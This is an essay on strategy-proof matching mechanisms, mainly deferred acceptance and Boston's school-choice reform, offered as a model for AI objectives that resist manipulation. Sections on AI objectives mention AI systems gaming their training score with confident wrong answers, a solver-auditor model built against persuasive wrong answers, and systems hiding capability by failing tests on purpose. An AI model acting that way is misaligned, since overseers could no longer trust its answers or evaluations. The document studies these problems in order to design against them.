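# Strategy-proofness in matching mechanisms as a model for manipulation-resistant AI objectives

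## Matching markets, truthful reports and AI objectives

A matching mechanism is a fixed rule that uses people's reports to assign, for example, pupils to school places or donated kidneys to patients. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Some school districts use mechanisms with this property, and the proof does not depend on how clever or honest the families are.

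AI developers seem to face a similar problem. They train a system towards an objective, often one inferred from people's stated preferences, and labelers, users or the system itself may gain by gaming that objective. How much matching theory can help developers depends on how alike the two problems are.

The theory goes back to 1962, when the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for pairing members of two groups, such as students and colleges. In 1984, the economist Alvin Roth found that American hospitals had been using essentially the same procedure to hire new doctors. Roth and Shapley shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for this work and the redesign of real markets that followed.

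### Allocation without prices

Most scarce goods go to the people who will pay for them. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives public-school places and human organs as examples of goods whose pricing raises legal and ethical objections.

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a supply exists, but under the United States Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023), anyone who buys or sells an organ for transplantation risks a fine of up to $50,000, five years in prison, or both. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, Roth (2007) traced such laws to a widespread distaste for the transaction. In an interview for Reason's *Should You Be Allowed To Sell a Kidney?* (2026), he defined a repugnant transaction as one that some people want to make and others want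 to forbid, even though it does not obviously harm them. People often object to paying for a transfer that they would accept as a gift or a swap. Kidney exchange avoids this objection because a patient whose willing donor is medically incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position, and no money changes hands. Congress exempted these paired donations from the ban in December 2007.

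School districts traditionally assigned children by home address. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez pointed out in *School Choice* (2003) that wealthy parents could always choose a school by moving house or paying for a private one. A district that wants to give other families a choice has to ask them which schools they prefer.

A bidder who overstates her interest in a painting may have to pay for it, but a parent who submits a false ranking of schools faces no such charge. Without prices, only the rule that assigns school places based on the rankings can discourage false reports.

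### What goes in and what comes out

The model of school assignment in *School Choice* takes as input each student's strict ranking of the schools (her preferences), each school's strict ordering of the students (its priorities), and each school's maximum number of seats (its capacity). The output is a matching, which assigns every student to one school without exceeding any school's capacity.

Preferences and priorities are both ranked lists, but students report their preferences, while state and local law sets the priorities. In Boston around 2000, children who had a sibling at the school and lived within walking distance came first, then children who only had a sibling there, then children who only lived within walking distance, then everyone else, with a lottery to break ties. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez therefore treat schools as objects that students consume, not as participants with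 preferences. They also argue that a school should not turn a child away for her personality or ability. The district then has to learn only the students' preferences, so the rule has to protect only the students' reports against manipulation.

Kidney exchange has a similar structure. The inputs are the patients, their willing donors and the medical facts about who can receive a kidney from whom, and the output is a set of swaps.

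### Strategy-proofness

A rule that colleges use to assign dormitory rooms shows strategy-proofness in its simplest form. A lottery puts the students in order. The first gets her favourite room, the second gets her favourite among those left, and so on. The rooms left for each student depend only on the people ahead of her. Her own report only determines which of those rooms she gets, so a false report can't get her a better room than a truthful one would.

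To state this in general, write $f$ for the mechanism, $t_i$ for participant $i$'s true preference, $r_i'$ for any false report she might make, and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. The mechanism is strategy-proof if

$$f(t_i, r_{-i}) \succeq_{t_i} f(r_i', r_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i,\ t_i,\ r_i' \text{ and } r_{-i},$$

where $\succeq_{t_i}$ means "is at least as good, judged by $i$'s true preference, as". In words, $i$ likes what she gets by telling the truth at least as much as what she would get by any lie.

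The definition is strong mainly because it holds for every $r_{-i}$. Truth is a best reply whether the others are honest, mistaken or scheming, so a parent doesn't need to predict what other parents will report. But the definition only covers one person changing her report alone, so a group that coordinates its lies may still gain. It also rules out only lies that help the liar, so a lie may still harm somebody else while making no difference to the liar.

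The dormitory rule does not work for schools, because a single lottery cannot respect priorities that differ from school to school. Boston's rule at the time, immediate acceptance, considered these priorities, but it made each round's acceptances final. A student could lose her priority at a school by not ranking it first, so families often did better by submitting a false list. Deferred acceptance, in which students propose to schools in the order they list them and schools hold their best proposals until the end, respects the priorities and is strategy-proof for students.

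A weaker property often goes by a similar name. Suppose a company pays two people to judge which of two answers is more helpful, and pays them only if they agree. If the other person reports honestly, and people who look at the same answers usually see them the same way, honesty is the best policy. If the other person always picks the longer answer, the best policy is to pick the longer answer too. Truth-telling here is an equilibrium, in the sense that it is best provided that the others are truthful:

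$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(t_i, t_{-i}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(r_i', t_{-i}))\big],$$

where $u_i$ measures how much $i$ likes an outcome and the average runs over what the others' true preferences $t_{-i}$ might be. Economists call this Bayesian incentive compatibility, and strategy-proofness dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. A claim that some AI training method is "incentive compatible" can mean either, and a method with only the weaker guarantee can fail as soon as a few participants stop being honest.

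The revelation principle explains why economists concentrate on truthful mechanisms. If a designer can reach an outcome in the equilibrium of some mechanism, she can also reach it with one that asks people for their preferences and makes honest answers an equilibrium. For each person, the new mechanism plays the strategy that someone with her reported preferences would have chosen in the old one, so lying could only replace her best strategy with another.

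By the revelation principle, a designer can get honest reports without giving up any outcome she could have achieved with strategic participants. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe incentive compatibility on this basis as a "free lunch". That is right only in a narrow sense, because the outcome she wants may still be one that no mechanism can achieve.

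### AI objectives and reward models

An AI objective is the quantity that training pushes a system's behaviour to increase. For a chess program a programmer can write it down: win the game. Nobody can write down "give a helpful and honest answer" in the same way, so developers estimate it from people's judgements. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A labeler sees a prompt and two answers from a language model and marks the better one. The developer collects many such comparisons and fits a reward model to them, usually a neural network that gives each answer a numerical score. The usual statistical assumption, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set out, is that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ with probability

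$$\sigma\big(u(y \mid x) - u(y' \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{e^a}{1+e^a},$$

where $u$ is the value of an answer to that person. Equal values give a probability of one half, and a lead of one unit gives about 73 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities agree as well as possible with the choices that the labelers made. The developer then trains the language model against the scores: it produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The behaviour that results is the system's policy, a map from situations to actions. (Some developers skip the reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly.)

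In economic terms, the comparisons are reports and the training procedure is a mechanism, even if nobody designed it as one. Pooling the comparisons settles disagreements among labelers. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review work showing that the usual way of fitting a reward model often amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Strategy-proofness is much harder to achieve for a shared decision, such as training a single model to serve everybody, than for a school mechanism that gives each student her own place.

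### Three positions from which to game an objective

Labelers, and anyone else whose reports shape the objective, can misreport before it is set. A labeler who wants the finished model to favor her views may exaggerate, or may mark an answer as worse when she thinks it is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may be strategic, ideologically motivated or inattentive. Strategy-proofness removes the gain from lying, so it doesn't help with labelers who click at random.

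Users meet the system after deployment, when the objective has already shaped it, and they can change what they show it. A job applicant who learns that a screening model favours certain phrases can add them to her CV. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. The applicant falsifies evidence about herself rather than a preference, since everyone knows that she wants the job. The counterpart of a strategy-proof mechanism would be a screening rule under which no applicant gets a better decision by doctoring her CV. A chat user who rates answers may also help shape the objective, if the developer later trains on the ratings.

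The AI system can itself game the objective, because training rewards it for a high score and the score is only a proxy for what people want. If a confident wrong answer scores better than an admission of ignorance, training will produce confident wrong answers. School choice has no equivalent, because a student's preferences exist before the rule that assigns her to a school, while training against the objective helps create whatever preferences the AI system has.

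### Earlier comparisons with mechanism design

Economists and computer scientists have applied ideas from mechanism design to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, for several purposes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites as one earlier example a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, which starts from the economics of incomplete contracts. An AI objective, like a contract, cannot cover every case in advance.

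Zhang and colleagues made incentive compatibility the goal. In their example, two greedy AI agents divide a cake for a human who wants equal shares. If the agent that cuts the cake must choose second, it cuts evenly without having to be made less greedy. They hope suitable rules could similarly align self-interested systems with human needs in many settings. Their formal condition is an equilibrium condition, which is weaker than strategy-proofness, and the example works because everyone knows exactly what the agents want.

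*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the punishment. One AI model, the solver, answers a question or abstains, and another, the auditor, decides whether to flag the answer. If $\Omega$ is the solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer and $D$ is the difference in reward between an answer that passes and one that the auditor catches, the solver is indifferent between good and bad behaviour when the auditor checks a share $\Omega/D$ of its answers. In equilibrium, doubling $D$ therefore halves how often the auditor checks, but it does not make good answers more common, because their frequency depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during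 training. With a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinations on programming tasks by as much as 52 percent compared with their best baselines. This is mechanism design, but it is not strategy-proof, because the solver's best behaviour always depends on what the auditor is doing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has funded this approach. Its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, supports the approach because treating AI systems as strategic should produce safeguards that still hold when the systems become more capable. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead one of the 60 projects that the institute chose from more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

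Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop the assumption that the designer knows the AI's preferences or capabilities. A system can hide capability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake capability it lacks. They prove a revelation principle for such agents, in which the system must find it best to report honestly and then act as instructed. They also study a simple model where a system's bias depends on its capability. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer does as well as if she could observe both traits, because systems cannot fake a high test result and a high result also indicates low bias. If more capable systems are more biased, asking systems to report their traits does not help her, and the best she can do is allow every system the same set of actions.

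All of this assumes that an AI system has preferences. Bergemann and colleagues offer three interpretations of what these are. They may be whatever training has reinforced. They may be shorthand for a pattern of consistent choices, with no claim about the system's inner workings. Or they may be a standard of consistency that strong systems will come to meet because inconsistent ones lose out in competition. Under all three interpretations, further training can change the preferences, and the UK AISI agenda notes that most economic models don't allow for a participant whose goals change in response to its own past actions.

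Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping people as the participants. They ask when a person could gain by misstating her preferences to a developer who combines everyone's reports into one model. Their definition is the one above, with expected welfare in place of a ranking. Averaged over any randomness in the mechanism, an honest report must leave her at least as well off as a false one, whatever the others report. Some rules meet this definition, such as picking a participant at random and giving the model her preferences. However, the analysis starts from preferences that people report in full, as a list of weights on known features of an answer. Labelers in RLHF reveal their preferences one noisy comparison at a time.

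## How deferred acceptance removes the gain from a false ranking

Immediate and deferred acceptance differ in when an acceptance becomes final. An example with three students and three one-seat schools shows why an honest ranking is risky under immediate acceptance and safe under deferred acceptance.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 1, 2, 3 |
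| 2 | A, B, C | B | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | B, A, C | C | 1, 2, 3 |

### Immediate acceptance

In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and admits them in priority order until it runs out of seats. In the second round, schools with seats left consider the remaining students who ranked them second, and so on down the lists.

Suppose all three students submit their true rankings. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A admits student 1, who has the higher priority there, and B admits student 3, its only applicant. In the second round, student 2 applies to B. She has the highest priority there, but its seat is already taken, so she ends up at C, her last choice.

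If student 2 ranks B first instead, B has two applicants in the first round and admits her. She gets a better school than she did with her true ranking, and student 3 goes to C in her place.

Student 2 could not have gotten into A, and by ranking it first she lost her priority at B. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, explain that under this rule students who rank a school higher go ahead of those who rank it lower, and the official priorities only settle ties between students who ranked it in the same position. The ranking a student submits therefore changes her own place in the queue.

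### Deferred acceptance

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) introduced a procedure that starts in the same way, with each student proposing to her first choice. But each school holds its highest-priority proposers only provisionally, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Each rejected student then proposes to the next school on her list, which compares her with the students it is already holding and keeps those with the highest priority. The provisional places become final when no school rejects anyone.

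With honest lists, the example runs like this:

| Step | New proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to A, 3 to B | A holds 1 and rejects 2; B holds 3 |
| 2 | 2 to B | B holds 2 and rejects 3 |
| 3 | 3 to A | A keeps 1 and rejects 3 |
| 4 | 3 to C | C holds 3 |

Student 2 now gets B by telling the truth. Her rejection from A didn't hurt her chances at B, because B had not yet finally admitted student 3. Each school ends up with the highest-priority students among all who proposed to it, regardless of when they proposed. A student can therefore rank a school first even if it is unlikely to admit her, and keep her full priority at every other school.

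The rule does not add any seats, so one student still has to go to C. That is now student 3, who has lower priority than student 1 at A and student 2 at B.

The result is also stable, meaning that no student prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority than her. If student 3 prefers B to her own school, she has already proposed to B, and B rejected her for someone with higher priority. Under immediate acceptance with honest lists, student 2 would have a legitimate complaint because she prefers B to C, and B admitted student 3, who has lower priority there. Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists, and that every student likes the one this procedure finds at least as much as any other stable matching.

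### Why the proposing side cannot gain

To show that lying is useless, we must also consider chains of rejections. When a school accepts a student's proposal, it may reject another student, who then proposes elsewhere and displaces a third. This chain can come back and push the first student out of her seat. Perhaps she could prevent that by submitting a false ranking.

Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, proved that a student cannot gain from a false ranking when students propose. They begin with equal numbers of students and universities and one place at each university. The order in which students propose does not affect the final matching, so they let the potential liar, whom they call Machiavelli, wait until all the others have a place. One university, W, then still has no applicant. Machiavelli starts to apply, which may set off a chain of rejections,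 and the process ends as soon as anyone applies to W.

The main step compares two runs. In the longer run, Machiavelli applies to every university he applies to in the shorter run, in any order, and perhaps to others. Every application and rejection in the shorter run then eventually happens in the longer one too, because extra applications only add competition. If a university rejects a student in the shorter run because someone better has applied, that better applicant also applies in the longer run. The university therefore rejects the student in both runs, and she applies to the next university on her list.

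Now suppose that honesty gets Machiavelli his fourth choice and that some lie gets him his second. In the honest run there is a moment when his third choice has just rejected him and nobody has yet applied to W. There are two cases:

1. The universities he applies to under the lie are all ones he truly likes at least as much as his second choice. They are then among his true top three, so everything that happens in the lying run has also happened in the honest run by that moment. But the lying run ends with an application to W, and in the honest run nobody has applied there yet. This is a contradiction.
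2. He also applies to some universities that he likes less than his second choice. Strike those from the false list. By the first case, the shortened list cannot win him his second choice, so that university must reject him. The same rejection then happens in the run with the full false list, and he cannot have kept the place.

The same argument works for any other pair of choices, and Dubins and Freedman extend the result to universities with several places.

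Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved the result differently. He first showed that if a lie gets a proposer a certain partner, ranking that partner first would also work. He then showed that if such a lie leaves the liar no worse off, it leaves no other proposer worse off either. Working backwards from the last proposal in the honest run, he found that the liar must end up with the same partner as in that run.

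Neither proof is easy to see in the procedure. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2026), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, describe the same rule in a way that makes the property plain. They define a student's menu as the set of schools she could obtain, given everyone else's reports. To find student 2's menu, we leave her out and let the schools propose to the other students. A ends up with student 1, B with student 3, and C with nobody. Her menu is B and C, because B prefers her to student 3 and C would rather have her than nobody. Deferred acceptance gives her whichever of the two she ranked higher. Her own list doesn't affect the menu, so she can do no better than rank the schools honestly.

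Under immediate acceptance, student 2 can also get either B or C, depending on what she reports, but an honest report gets her the one she likes less.

The guarantee does not fully extend to groups. Dubins and Freedman proved that a group of students cannot lie in a way that gives every member a better place. They had hoped to show that if one member gained, another must lose, but David Gale sent them a counterexample. In it, a student whose honest list gets her only her second choice puts that school first instead. She still gets it, but she no longer displaces anyone on the way, and both of the other students move up to their first choices. She could do them this favour at no cost to herself. (That honest lists leave such an improvement unused is part of the price of stability.)

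### How Boston families played the old rule

Boston assigned more than 75,000 students by immediate acceptance between 1999 and 2005, according to Pathak and Sönmez's *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008). The rule's weakness was publicly known, and the district's own guide suggested that parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" consider less popular schools. The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, advised parents to rank either an undersubscribed school first, or a popular one first and a safe one second.

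When Abdulkadiroğlu and his colleagues first met the school department in 2003, staff doubted that parents misreported their preferences, but their answers to the economists' questions suggested that some did. Staff said that the Lyndon was the most popular elementary school, but that not every nearby family ranked it first because you couldn't get in without priority.

The department gave the economists its data and asked them to prove the point. This was difficult because the data contained the lists that families submitted but not their true preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family preferred. They called a school overdemanded if more students ranked it first than it had seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so ranking it second cannot get a student in, and it delays her application to her third choice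 by a round, during which other students may take the seats there.

Many families seem to have understood this. In 2001–02 the Lyndon school had 50 places, and 151 students ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. At the Quincy school, 187 ranked it first and 35 ranked it second. Other schools in the same zones had a much smaller drop from first to second choices. Across the city's elementary schools, the gap was wider at those that had been overdemanded the year before. This pattern fits strategic ranking better than it fits geography, though a gap could also arise if, for example, only the families living near a school wanted it.

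Other families did not understand it, or did not know which schools were overdemanded. Of 15,135 applicants in the main entry grades, 2,910 (19 percent) ranked overdemanded schools first and second. About 27 percent of these students got none of the schools they listed, compared with 5 to 9 percent of all applicants, depending on the grade.

That comparison exaggerates the harm, because families who aim for popular schools run a higher risk under any rule. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore reran the assignment with the wasted second choice deleted. Of the 782 students who had been left unassigned, 63 would have received a school they had listed. This is a lower bound on how many families lost out, since it corrects only one kind of mistake. If the same students had dropped their first choice instead, about 39 percent would have received a listed school, though some may have thought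 their first choice worth the risk.

The mistake was especially common at schools that took students from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants, so the 536 students who ranked it second had no chance of getting in. The economists suggest that these families lacked a neighbourhood parents' group to warn them.

Pathak and Sönmez modelled a market with sincere families, who always report their true rankings, and sophisticated families, who choose their best reply. They proved that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable matchings of an altered market, in which sincere students lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. In the most favourable of these equilibria, each sophisticated student does at least as well as she would under deferred acceptance.

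This may explain a surprising request. At a public hearing in June 2005, the leader of the West Zone Parents Group asked the city to keep the old algorithm and give parents more resources to make informed choices. If every family were sophisticated, all of them should have welcomed the change to deferred acceptance, because every equilibrium under the old algorithm would produce a stable matching, and deferred acceptance gives each student the best school she can get in any stable matching. Sophisticated families can lose from the change only if other families are naive.

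Not every sincere student loses from immediate acceptance, however. In the three-student example, if everyone is honest, student 3 gets B under immediate acceptance and only C under deferred acceptance. She gains because her true first choice is a school that student 2 ranked second. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) studies large markets with coarse priorities, where many students have the same priority at a school. It finds that many sincere students may prefer immediate acceptance and many sophisticated students may prefer deferred acceptance. Boston's priorities were coarse in this way. The claim that naive families lose as a group is therefore less secure than the evidence that particular families made mistakes that hurt them.

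### The decision to switch

Under the old system, between 77 and 86 percent of students received the school they had listed first, depending on the grade. But many had listed a school first because they expected to get in, so this high rate was weak evidence that students were getting what they wanted.

When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues applied deferred acceptance to the existing elementary-school lists, the share of students who got their stated first choice fell from 77.9 to 73.7 percent. They did this to check what would happen if families kept strategising out of habit for a few years. The two rules gave similar results overall, so the risk in switching was small.

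Thomas Payzant, the superintendent of schools, recommended deferred acceptance in May 2005, and the Boston School Committee voted for it in July. His main reason was that families could list their true choices without endangering their chances of a place. He also argued that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field", because it reduces the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. His department added that it could now give parents simple and correct advice, and could use the lists to see which schools families actually valued. The old lists could not show this reliably because they partly reflected guesses about what other parents would do.

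Parents at the hearing described their experience with the old rule. One father, who had been through the process 12 times with four children, had found himself telling callers, "don't make your first choice your first choice." He thought the rule was even crueller to parents who had never heard this advice.

A community task force had earlier preferred top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof like deferred acceptance but in effect lets students trade their priorities at different schools. Payzant acknowledged that this might get more students into schools they liked. But he thought some priorities, such as the one for having a sibling at the school, belonged to a particular student at a particular school, and that families should not be able to trade them.

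### Where the guarantee stops

Deferred acceptance keeps students from gaining by a false ranking because the students propose. A school could still gain by misreporting its preferences, but Boston's schools had none to report. The problem can arise in markets where both sides have preferences, such as the one that matches new doctors to hospitals.

Roth proved that no stable rule can be strategy-proof for both sides. His example, with doctors and hospitals in place of his men and women, has three of each:

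| Doctor | True ranking | Hospital | True ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, X, Z | X | 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | X, Y, Z | Y | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | X, Y, Z | Z | 1, 2, 3 |

This market has exactly two stable matchings. Doctor 2 goes to Z in both. In one of them, doctor 1 goes to Y and doctor 3 to X, which gives both doctors their first choice. In the other, doctor 1 goes to X and doctor 3 to Y, which gives both hospitals theirs. A stable rule has to pick one of the two, and whichever it picks, somebody can gain by lying:

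- If the rule picks the matching that the doctors prefer, hospital X can claim to rank doctor 2 above doctor 3. Doctor 2 and hospital X would then appear to prefer each other to their assigned partners, so this matching no longer counts as stable. The rule must switch to the other one, and X gets doctor 1, its favourite.
- If the rule picks the matching that the hospitals prefer, doctor 1 can claim to like X least. Doctor 1 and hospital Z then appear to prefer each other, the rule must switch, and doctor 1 gets Y.

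The conflict comes from stability. If the doctors choose hospitals in a fixed order, as in the dormitory lottery, nobody on either side can gain by lying, because the rule ignores what the hospitals want. But the result may be unstable. *Minimizing Instability in Two-Sided Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanisms via Linear Programming* (Sugano, 2025) calculates how close to stability a rule can come if it must be strategy-proof for both sides. With two students and two schools, and everyone preferring any match to none, full stability is possible. With three of each, every such rule that does not use chance will sometimes leave at least two student-school pairs in which each would rather be matched with the other.

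Roth thought the problem was manageable when one side consists of institutions. If the individuals on the other side propose, they cannot gain from a false ranking. The institutions never gain by lying about their first choice, and if they rank applicants by grades or test scores, outsiders can check the rest of the ranking. Letting the institutions propose instead would not ensure that they rank truthfully, because, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues note, no stable rule is strategy-proof for schools with many seats.

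A school can also misreport how many seats it has. Suppose that school X has two seats and school Y has one. X ranks the students 1, 2, 3, while Y puts student 3 first. Student 1 prefers Y, and students 2 and 3 prefer X. If X declares both seats, it gets students 2 and 3. If it declares only one, it holds student 2 and rejects student 3. Student 3 then goes to Y and displaces student 1, who goes to X and displaces student 2. Student 2 now has no place, so X can offer her the hidden seat and end up with students 1 and 2, its two favourites. Sönmez proved in 1997 that no stable rule can always prevent schools from gaining by understating their capacity. A district can prevent this by counting the seats itself.

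The protection for students is also limited, because the proof assumes they can list as many schools as they like. Suppose the district in the first example allows only two. If student 3 honestly lists B and A, both reject her and she has no school, even though C has a free seat. If she had listed B and C, she would have got C. So she has to guess which schools she can get into, much as Boston's parents did under immediate acceptance.

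Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in *Constrained school choice*, analysed limits on the length of a student's list because most districts that use such rules impose them. Once a student has decided which schools to list, she still cannot gain by ranking them out of her true order, since the original proof applies to the shortened list. A student who would accept only two schools loses nothing from a limit of two, but for students who would accept more, the choice of which schools to list becomes strategic. Haeringer and Klijn showed that the resulting equilibria can be unstable unless the schools' priorities meet strict conditions.

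Boston's old rule let students rank at most five schools, which made little difference because fewer than 1 percent of students received their fifth choice. A long list is much more useful under deferred acceptance, since a student can be rejected many times and still have her full priority at the next school. By the 2007–08 school year, Boston was using deferred acceptance with no limit on list length.

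## Why a private assignment can be strategy-proof and a shared decision usually cannot

Under deferred acceptance, student 2 in the three-student example could get school B or school C, and she received whichever she ranked higher. Every strategy-proof assignment rule likewise gives each participant the option they rank highest among those they could get. It is much harder to build a voting rule that does this for every voter.

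### The menu test

If $f_i$ is what the mechanism gives participant $i$, her menu (everything she could get, given the others' reports) is

$$M_i(r_{-i}) = \{\, f_i(r_i, r_{-i}) : r_i \text{ is any report she could make} \,\}.$$

A participant's menu depends only on $r_{-i}$, the other participants' reports, so she cannot change it. Peter Hammond proved in *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979) that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each participant her favourite item on her menu.

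Gonczarowski and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a mechanism is strategy-proof, but an honest report gets a student something worse than another item on her menu. Some other report would get her that item, so she could gain by lying, which contradicts strategy-proofness. Conversely, suppose an honest report always gets each student the best item on her menu. Any lie also gets her an item on that menu, so she can't gain by lying.

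This suggests a slow way to find a student's menu under any strategy-proof rule, which is to run the rule once for each school, with her list naming only that school, and see whether she gets in. Three well-known rules have quicker methods.

**Serial dictatorship** is the economists' name for the dormitory rule, in which students choose in a fixed order. A student's menu is whatever the students ahead of her did not take.

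David Gale devised the **top trading cycles** rule, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974. Each student points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority there. Following the arrows eventually leads back to a student or school already visited, so there is always at least one loop. Every student in a loop takes a seat at the school she points to and leaves. The process repeats with the remaining students and seats.

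In the three-student example, A and C point to student 1, and B points to student 2. Student 1 points to A, which points back, so she gets it. Student 2 then gets B in the same way, and student 3 gets C. Deferred acceptance gives the same result. If student 1 preferred B to A instead, she would point to B, B to student 2, student 2 to A, and A to student 1. The two students would trade priorities, and both would get their first choice. Deferred acceptance would still assign student 1 to A and student 2 to B, which is worse for both of them. But the trade is not stable, because student 3 also prefers B to her own school and has higher priority at B than student 1.

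The order in which the rule clears loops does not affect the result. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore find a student's menu by first clearing loops that do not include her until none remain. The arrows from every remaining school then lead to her. Whichever of these schools she points to will complete a loop, so her menu is all the remaining schools. In the example, the menus are {A, B, C} for student 1, {B, C} for student 2 and {C} for student 3. Student 1 could get B, where she has the lowest priority, because student 2 would trade it for A.

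In deferred acceptance, the method that found student 2's menu works for every student. To find a student's menu, the schools propose to all the other students. Her menu is every school that would rather admit her than keep the result it gets without her.

| Student left out | Result without her | Her menu | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A takes 2, B takes 3, C is empty | A, C | A |
| 2 | A takes 1, B takes 3, C is empty | B, C | B |
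| 3 | A takes 1, B takes 2, C is empty | C | C |

The schools propose here, although the students propose in the rule itself, and Gonczarowski and colleagues explain why with a small example. Student 1 prefers school X to school Y, and student 2 prefers Y to X. X ranks student 2 first, a newcomer second and student 1 third. Y ranks student 1 first, the newcomer second and student 2 third. If the two students propose without the newcomer, each gets her favourite school. Both schools would rather have the newcomer, but neither would keep her. If she applies to X, she displaces student 1, who goes to Y and displaces student 2, who goes to X and displaces the newcomer. If the schools propose instead, X gets student 2 and Y gets student 1. Neither school prefers the newcomer to its student, so her menu is correctly empty.

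The proof that the method always works starts with a student who lists only one school. Because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, the school is on her menu exactly when this list gets her in. Roth proved that the same students go unmatched in every stable matching, so whether the list gets her in doesn't depend on whether students or schools propose. When schools propose, the school makes her an offer only if no student it ranks higher has kept its offer.

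This method finds one student's place without working out everyone else's. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small change to the usual description of deferred acceptance can make it find her place this way and also produce the whole matching. Suppose a description reads students' lists from the top, works out one student's menu before looking at her list, and then produces the whole matching. The memory it needs must grow with the square of the number of students, while the usual description, like the modified one of top trading cycles, needs memory roughly proportional to that number. This may be why it is so hard to see from the usual description that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof.

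Even the best school on a student's menu may be low on her list. Gonczarowski and colleagues consider a market where there is one more student than there are one-seat schools and everyone's rankings are random. By their formula, if there are 1,000 schools, a student's menu contains fewer than eight of them on average, and she can expect to get about her 118th choice at best. With one student fewer, she could expect roughly her seventh choice.

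### When everyone gets the same outcome

Suppose three members of a school board must choose one of four sites, a, b, c and d, for a new school. Member 1 ranks them a, b, c, d. Members 2 and 3 both rank them c, b, d, a. They use a Borda count, which gives a site three points for each first place, two for each second place and one for each third. If everyone is honest, c wins with seven points and b comes second with six. If member 1 submits b, a, d, c instead, b wins by seven points to six, and she prefers b to c.

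Given the other two ballots, member 1's menu is b and c, because a and d are too far behind to win however she votes. If she votes honestly, she gets the one she likes less, so the Borda count fails the menu test.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions:

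- It always picks a single winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- No voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.
- It is strategy-proof.

Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg later found a proof that uses menus. Take two voters, Ann and Ben, and a strategy-proof rule under which at least three options can win. Each ballot Ann might cast leaves Ben a menu of options, and the winner is his favourite on it. The proof narrows down what this menu can be.

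1. *Ann's first choice, x, is always on Ben's menu.* Since x can win, Ben has some ballot against which Ann could obtain it, and by the menu test she gets x against that ballot whenever she ranks it first. It follows that if both voters rank x first, x wins.
2. *Ben's menu depends only on Ann's first choice.* Suppose that two of Ann's possible ballots both put x first, but only one of them leaves z on Ben's menu. If Ben ranks z first and x second, that ballot makes z win and the other makes x win. If the ballot that leaves z on the menu is her honest one, she can gain by casting the other.
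3. *Ben's menu contains either x alone or every option.* Suppose that it contains y but not z. Let Ann rank x first and z above y, and let Ben rank z first and y second. Then y wins. If Ann had copied Ben's ballot, z would have won, and she prefers z to y.
4. *The answer is the same whatever Ann's first choice is.* Suppose that Ben's menu is x alone when Ann ranks x first, but contains every option when she ranks y first. Let her true ranking be y, x, z, and let Ben rank z first. Then z wins, but she could have got x by ranking it first.

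So either Ben's menu always contains only Ann's first choice, which makes Ann a dictator, or it always contains every option, which makes Ben a dictator. The argument extends to more voters by induction. It fails with only two options because steps 3 and 4 require a third. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof.

School assignment also produces a collective outcome. With three students and three one-seat schools, the mechanism picks one of six possible matchings. But each student cares only about her own seat. Two of the six matchings send student 1 to school A, and she is indifferent between them, whereas the theorem assumes that she might rank one first and the other last.

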